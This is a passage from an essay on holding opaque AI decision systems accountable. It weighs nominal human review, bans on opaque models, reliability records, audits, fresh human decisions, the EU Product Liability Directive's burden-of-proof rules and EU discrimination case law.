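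*Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the requirement that developers enable overseers to be aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. Awareness may not be enough, because the experiments on over-reliance suggest that even trained professionals follow bad advice, and an officer who knows about this tendency still has to work out which recommendations are wrong.

### When review is only nominal

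Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that meaningful control requires people to understand the system, be able to intervene and remain responsible for the result. A design undermines this control if it prevents human corrections from taking effect, for example if a bank's software still sends a refusal after an officer marks the applicant as creditworthy.

Most nominal review is harder to spot. A loan officer with 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, including any telephone calls. If she can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a report to reject it, she has a reason to accept it. She may also expect more blame if she approves a borrower against the model's advice and he defaults than if she refuses someone who would have repaid, since nobody will find out about the second mistake.

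The share of recommendations that officers reject is a poor test of whether they are really reviewing them. If the model is wrong about ten applicants in every hundred and an officer rejects five recommendations, she may have caught five mistakes or overturned five correct ones. The bank can learn more by planting files with known errors, as Pesch suggested for official decisions, and by checking whether officers had information that the model lacked.

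The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that better procedures will be enough. In a 2022 paper, he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He warned that such policies can make flawed systems look legitimate and let agencies and suppliers blame the overseer. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using the algorithm and to show that the proposed oversight works. This seems a better starting point than assuming that an official will catch errors the developers missed.

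### Forbidding the system

If nobody can explain a system's decisions and oversight doesn't solve the problem, a regulator can forbid the system. Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would allow the opaque model but require its developer to report the accuracy of readable alternatives.

Under a ban, the forum can still question the grounds for each decision, and the affected person can still dispute them. But the bank gives up whatever the opaque model did better, which is the loss London warned about in medicine. A ban also doesn't guarantee better explanations if the bank goes back to loan officers who can't accurately explain their own decisions.

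Rudin's limited ban avoids much of this drawback, but someone has to define "equally well". A regulator could treat models half a point apart as equal for small loans and set a stricter standard for cancer diagnosis. A company that wants to keep its opaque model could also put little effort into building a readable one. Under the weaker proposal, critics with access to the data could at least expose this by building a better readable model.

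### Relying on a good record

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a different answer in a 2021 paper on medical AI. Under their "computational reliabilism", doctors can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if the process that produces them is reliable. Several kinds of evidence can support this:

- tests of whether the software does what its designers intended and whether its results match observations,
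- checks that the results hold up when conditions change,
- its record of successes and failures in earlier use, and
- the judgement of experts in the field.

This approach preserves an organisation's duty to justify using the system, because the hospital has to produce the evidence and a regulator can reject it. However, it doesn't provide the reasons for an individual result. Durán and Jongsma don't claim that reliability answers every question about a patient's care. A doctor may be justified in believing a diagnosis and still have to consider whether the treatment is right for the patient.

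Critics can object that a system may be reliable overall but not for the person concerned. Suppose a bank's model is right about 96% of 9,500 applicants with long credit histories and 70% of 500 recent immigrants. Its overall accuracy is 94.7%, but an immigrant can learn very little from that figure about her own refusal. The bank could report accuracy for each group separately, but it can't test every combination of facts that might matter.

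A model's good record may also depend on irrelevant information. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. Such a network could pass every test at one hospital and fail at another with different equipment. Tests in several hospitals might reveal the failure, but someone would probably have to examine the model or the images to find the cause.

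### Sending in an auditor

An auditor can look for such causes if she has access to the model's internals. In a 2024 paper, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that sending a system inputs and studying its outputs isn't enough for a rigorous audit. With the parameters and internal calculations, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that make the system fail and investigate why it fails. With the training data, code and documentation, they can also trace problems to the developers' choices.

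An audit allows expert questioning even if the company has to keep its model secret from everyone else. But the affected person gets no direct answer and has to trust an auditor she has never met. Audits also usually concern the whole system, so an auditor may find the model acceptable without examining the decision to refuse her.

Companies object that auditors could leak valuable models, though they can reduce this risk by having auditors work on company premises. Outsiders worry more about independence, since the company often chooses and pays the auditor. Access also doesn't make a network understandable, and an auditor who can see every parameter may still miss a problem that nobody has a good test for.

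New York City's experience shows that an audit law can achieve little even when it requires much less. The city requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't conclude that the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered.

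### Asking a person to decide again

Another option is to let the applicant ask for a fresh decision by a person. A bank officer would ignore the score of 612, consider the file from the beginning, and write down the reasons for the new decision. The applicant could still contest the refusal, and would have someone who can answer questions. But even if the officer approves the loan, nobody learns why the model refused it, and the model may refuse the next similar applicant too.

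This works only if the officer can decide differently from the model. It would help if she didn't see the score first, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. She also shouldn't have to defend every disagreement with the model to her manager.

In a 2020 article, the legal scholar Aziz Huq criticised a general right to a human decision, arguing that human decision-makers can also be biased and opaque, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better. His objection is strongest where a fresh decision would replace an accurate system's judgment with a careless official's. It is weaker when the applicant has new information that the model never received, such as a job contract she signed yesterday. Fresh decisions also help only those who ask for them, so they can't replace checks on the model itself.

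### Making the manufacturer prove its case

The law can also make the company bear the risk of a decision that remains unexplained. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, does this for dangerous products, including software. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that was 9 December until a correction published in May 2026. A directive from 1985 still covers older products.

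Suppose an insulin pump uses an opaque model to set doses, and a patient collapses after an overdose. She normally has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. CMS, a law firm, reports that many people who responded to a public consultation considered this burden an obstacle. The directive makes it lighter in several steps:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
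2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable way.
3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
4. If the manufacturer does disclose it, but technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume whichever of these she couldn't prove.
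5. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for instance with logs showing that the pump delivered a safe dose and that the patient injected more insulin herself.

A manufacturer that can't explain its model may therefore lose a case it could have won with better evidence. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep logs and build systems that experts can examine. Under the directive, they can still face the consequences and some of the questioning that Bovens included in accountability, but the patient may receive compensation without learning why the pump gave her an overdose.

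Manufacturers can object that they may have to pay for injuries their products didn't cause. Patients can object that "excessively difficult" and "likely" are vague, and that someone with a single injury may struggle to show that a defect is likely. Opacity can also help manufacturers, because they escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Manufacturers of opaque models will be tempted to use this defence, although the test is what could have been discovered, not what the company knew. Member states may exclude the defence for certain products.

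This directive does not help the refused loan applicant, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, but not the loss of a loan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have eased the burden of proof in other claims about AI, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

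A borrower who suspects discrimination may have more success with an older rule. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that women couldn't tell why they earned less than men. The Court of Justice held that once the women had shown that they earned less on average, across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system didn't discriminate. EU law now applies similar rules to ethnic and sex discrimination in services such as lending. A borrower still needs some initial evidence, and the bank usually holds the statistics. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to demand the employer's information, but that a national court could hold against the employer its refusal to disclose anything.
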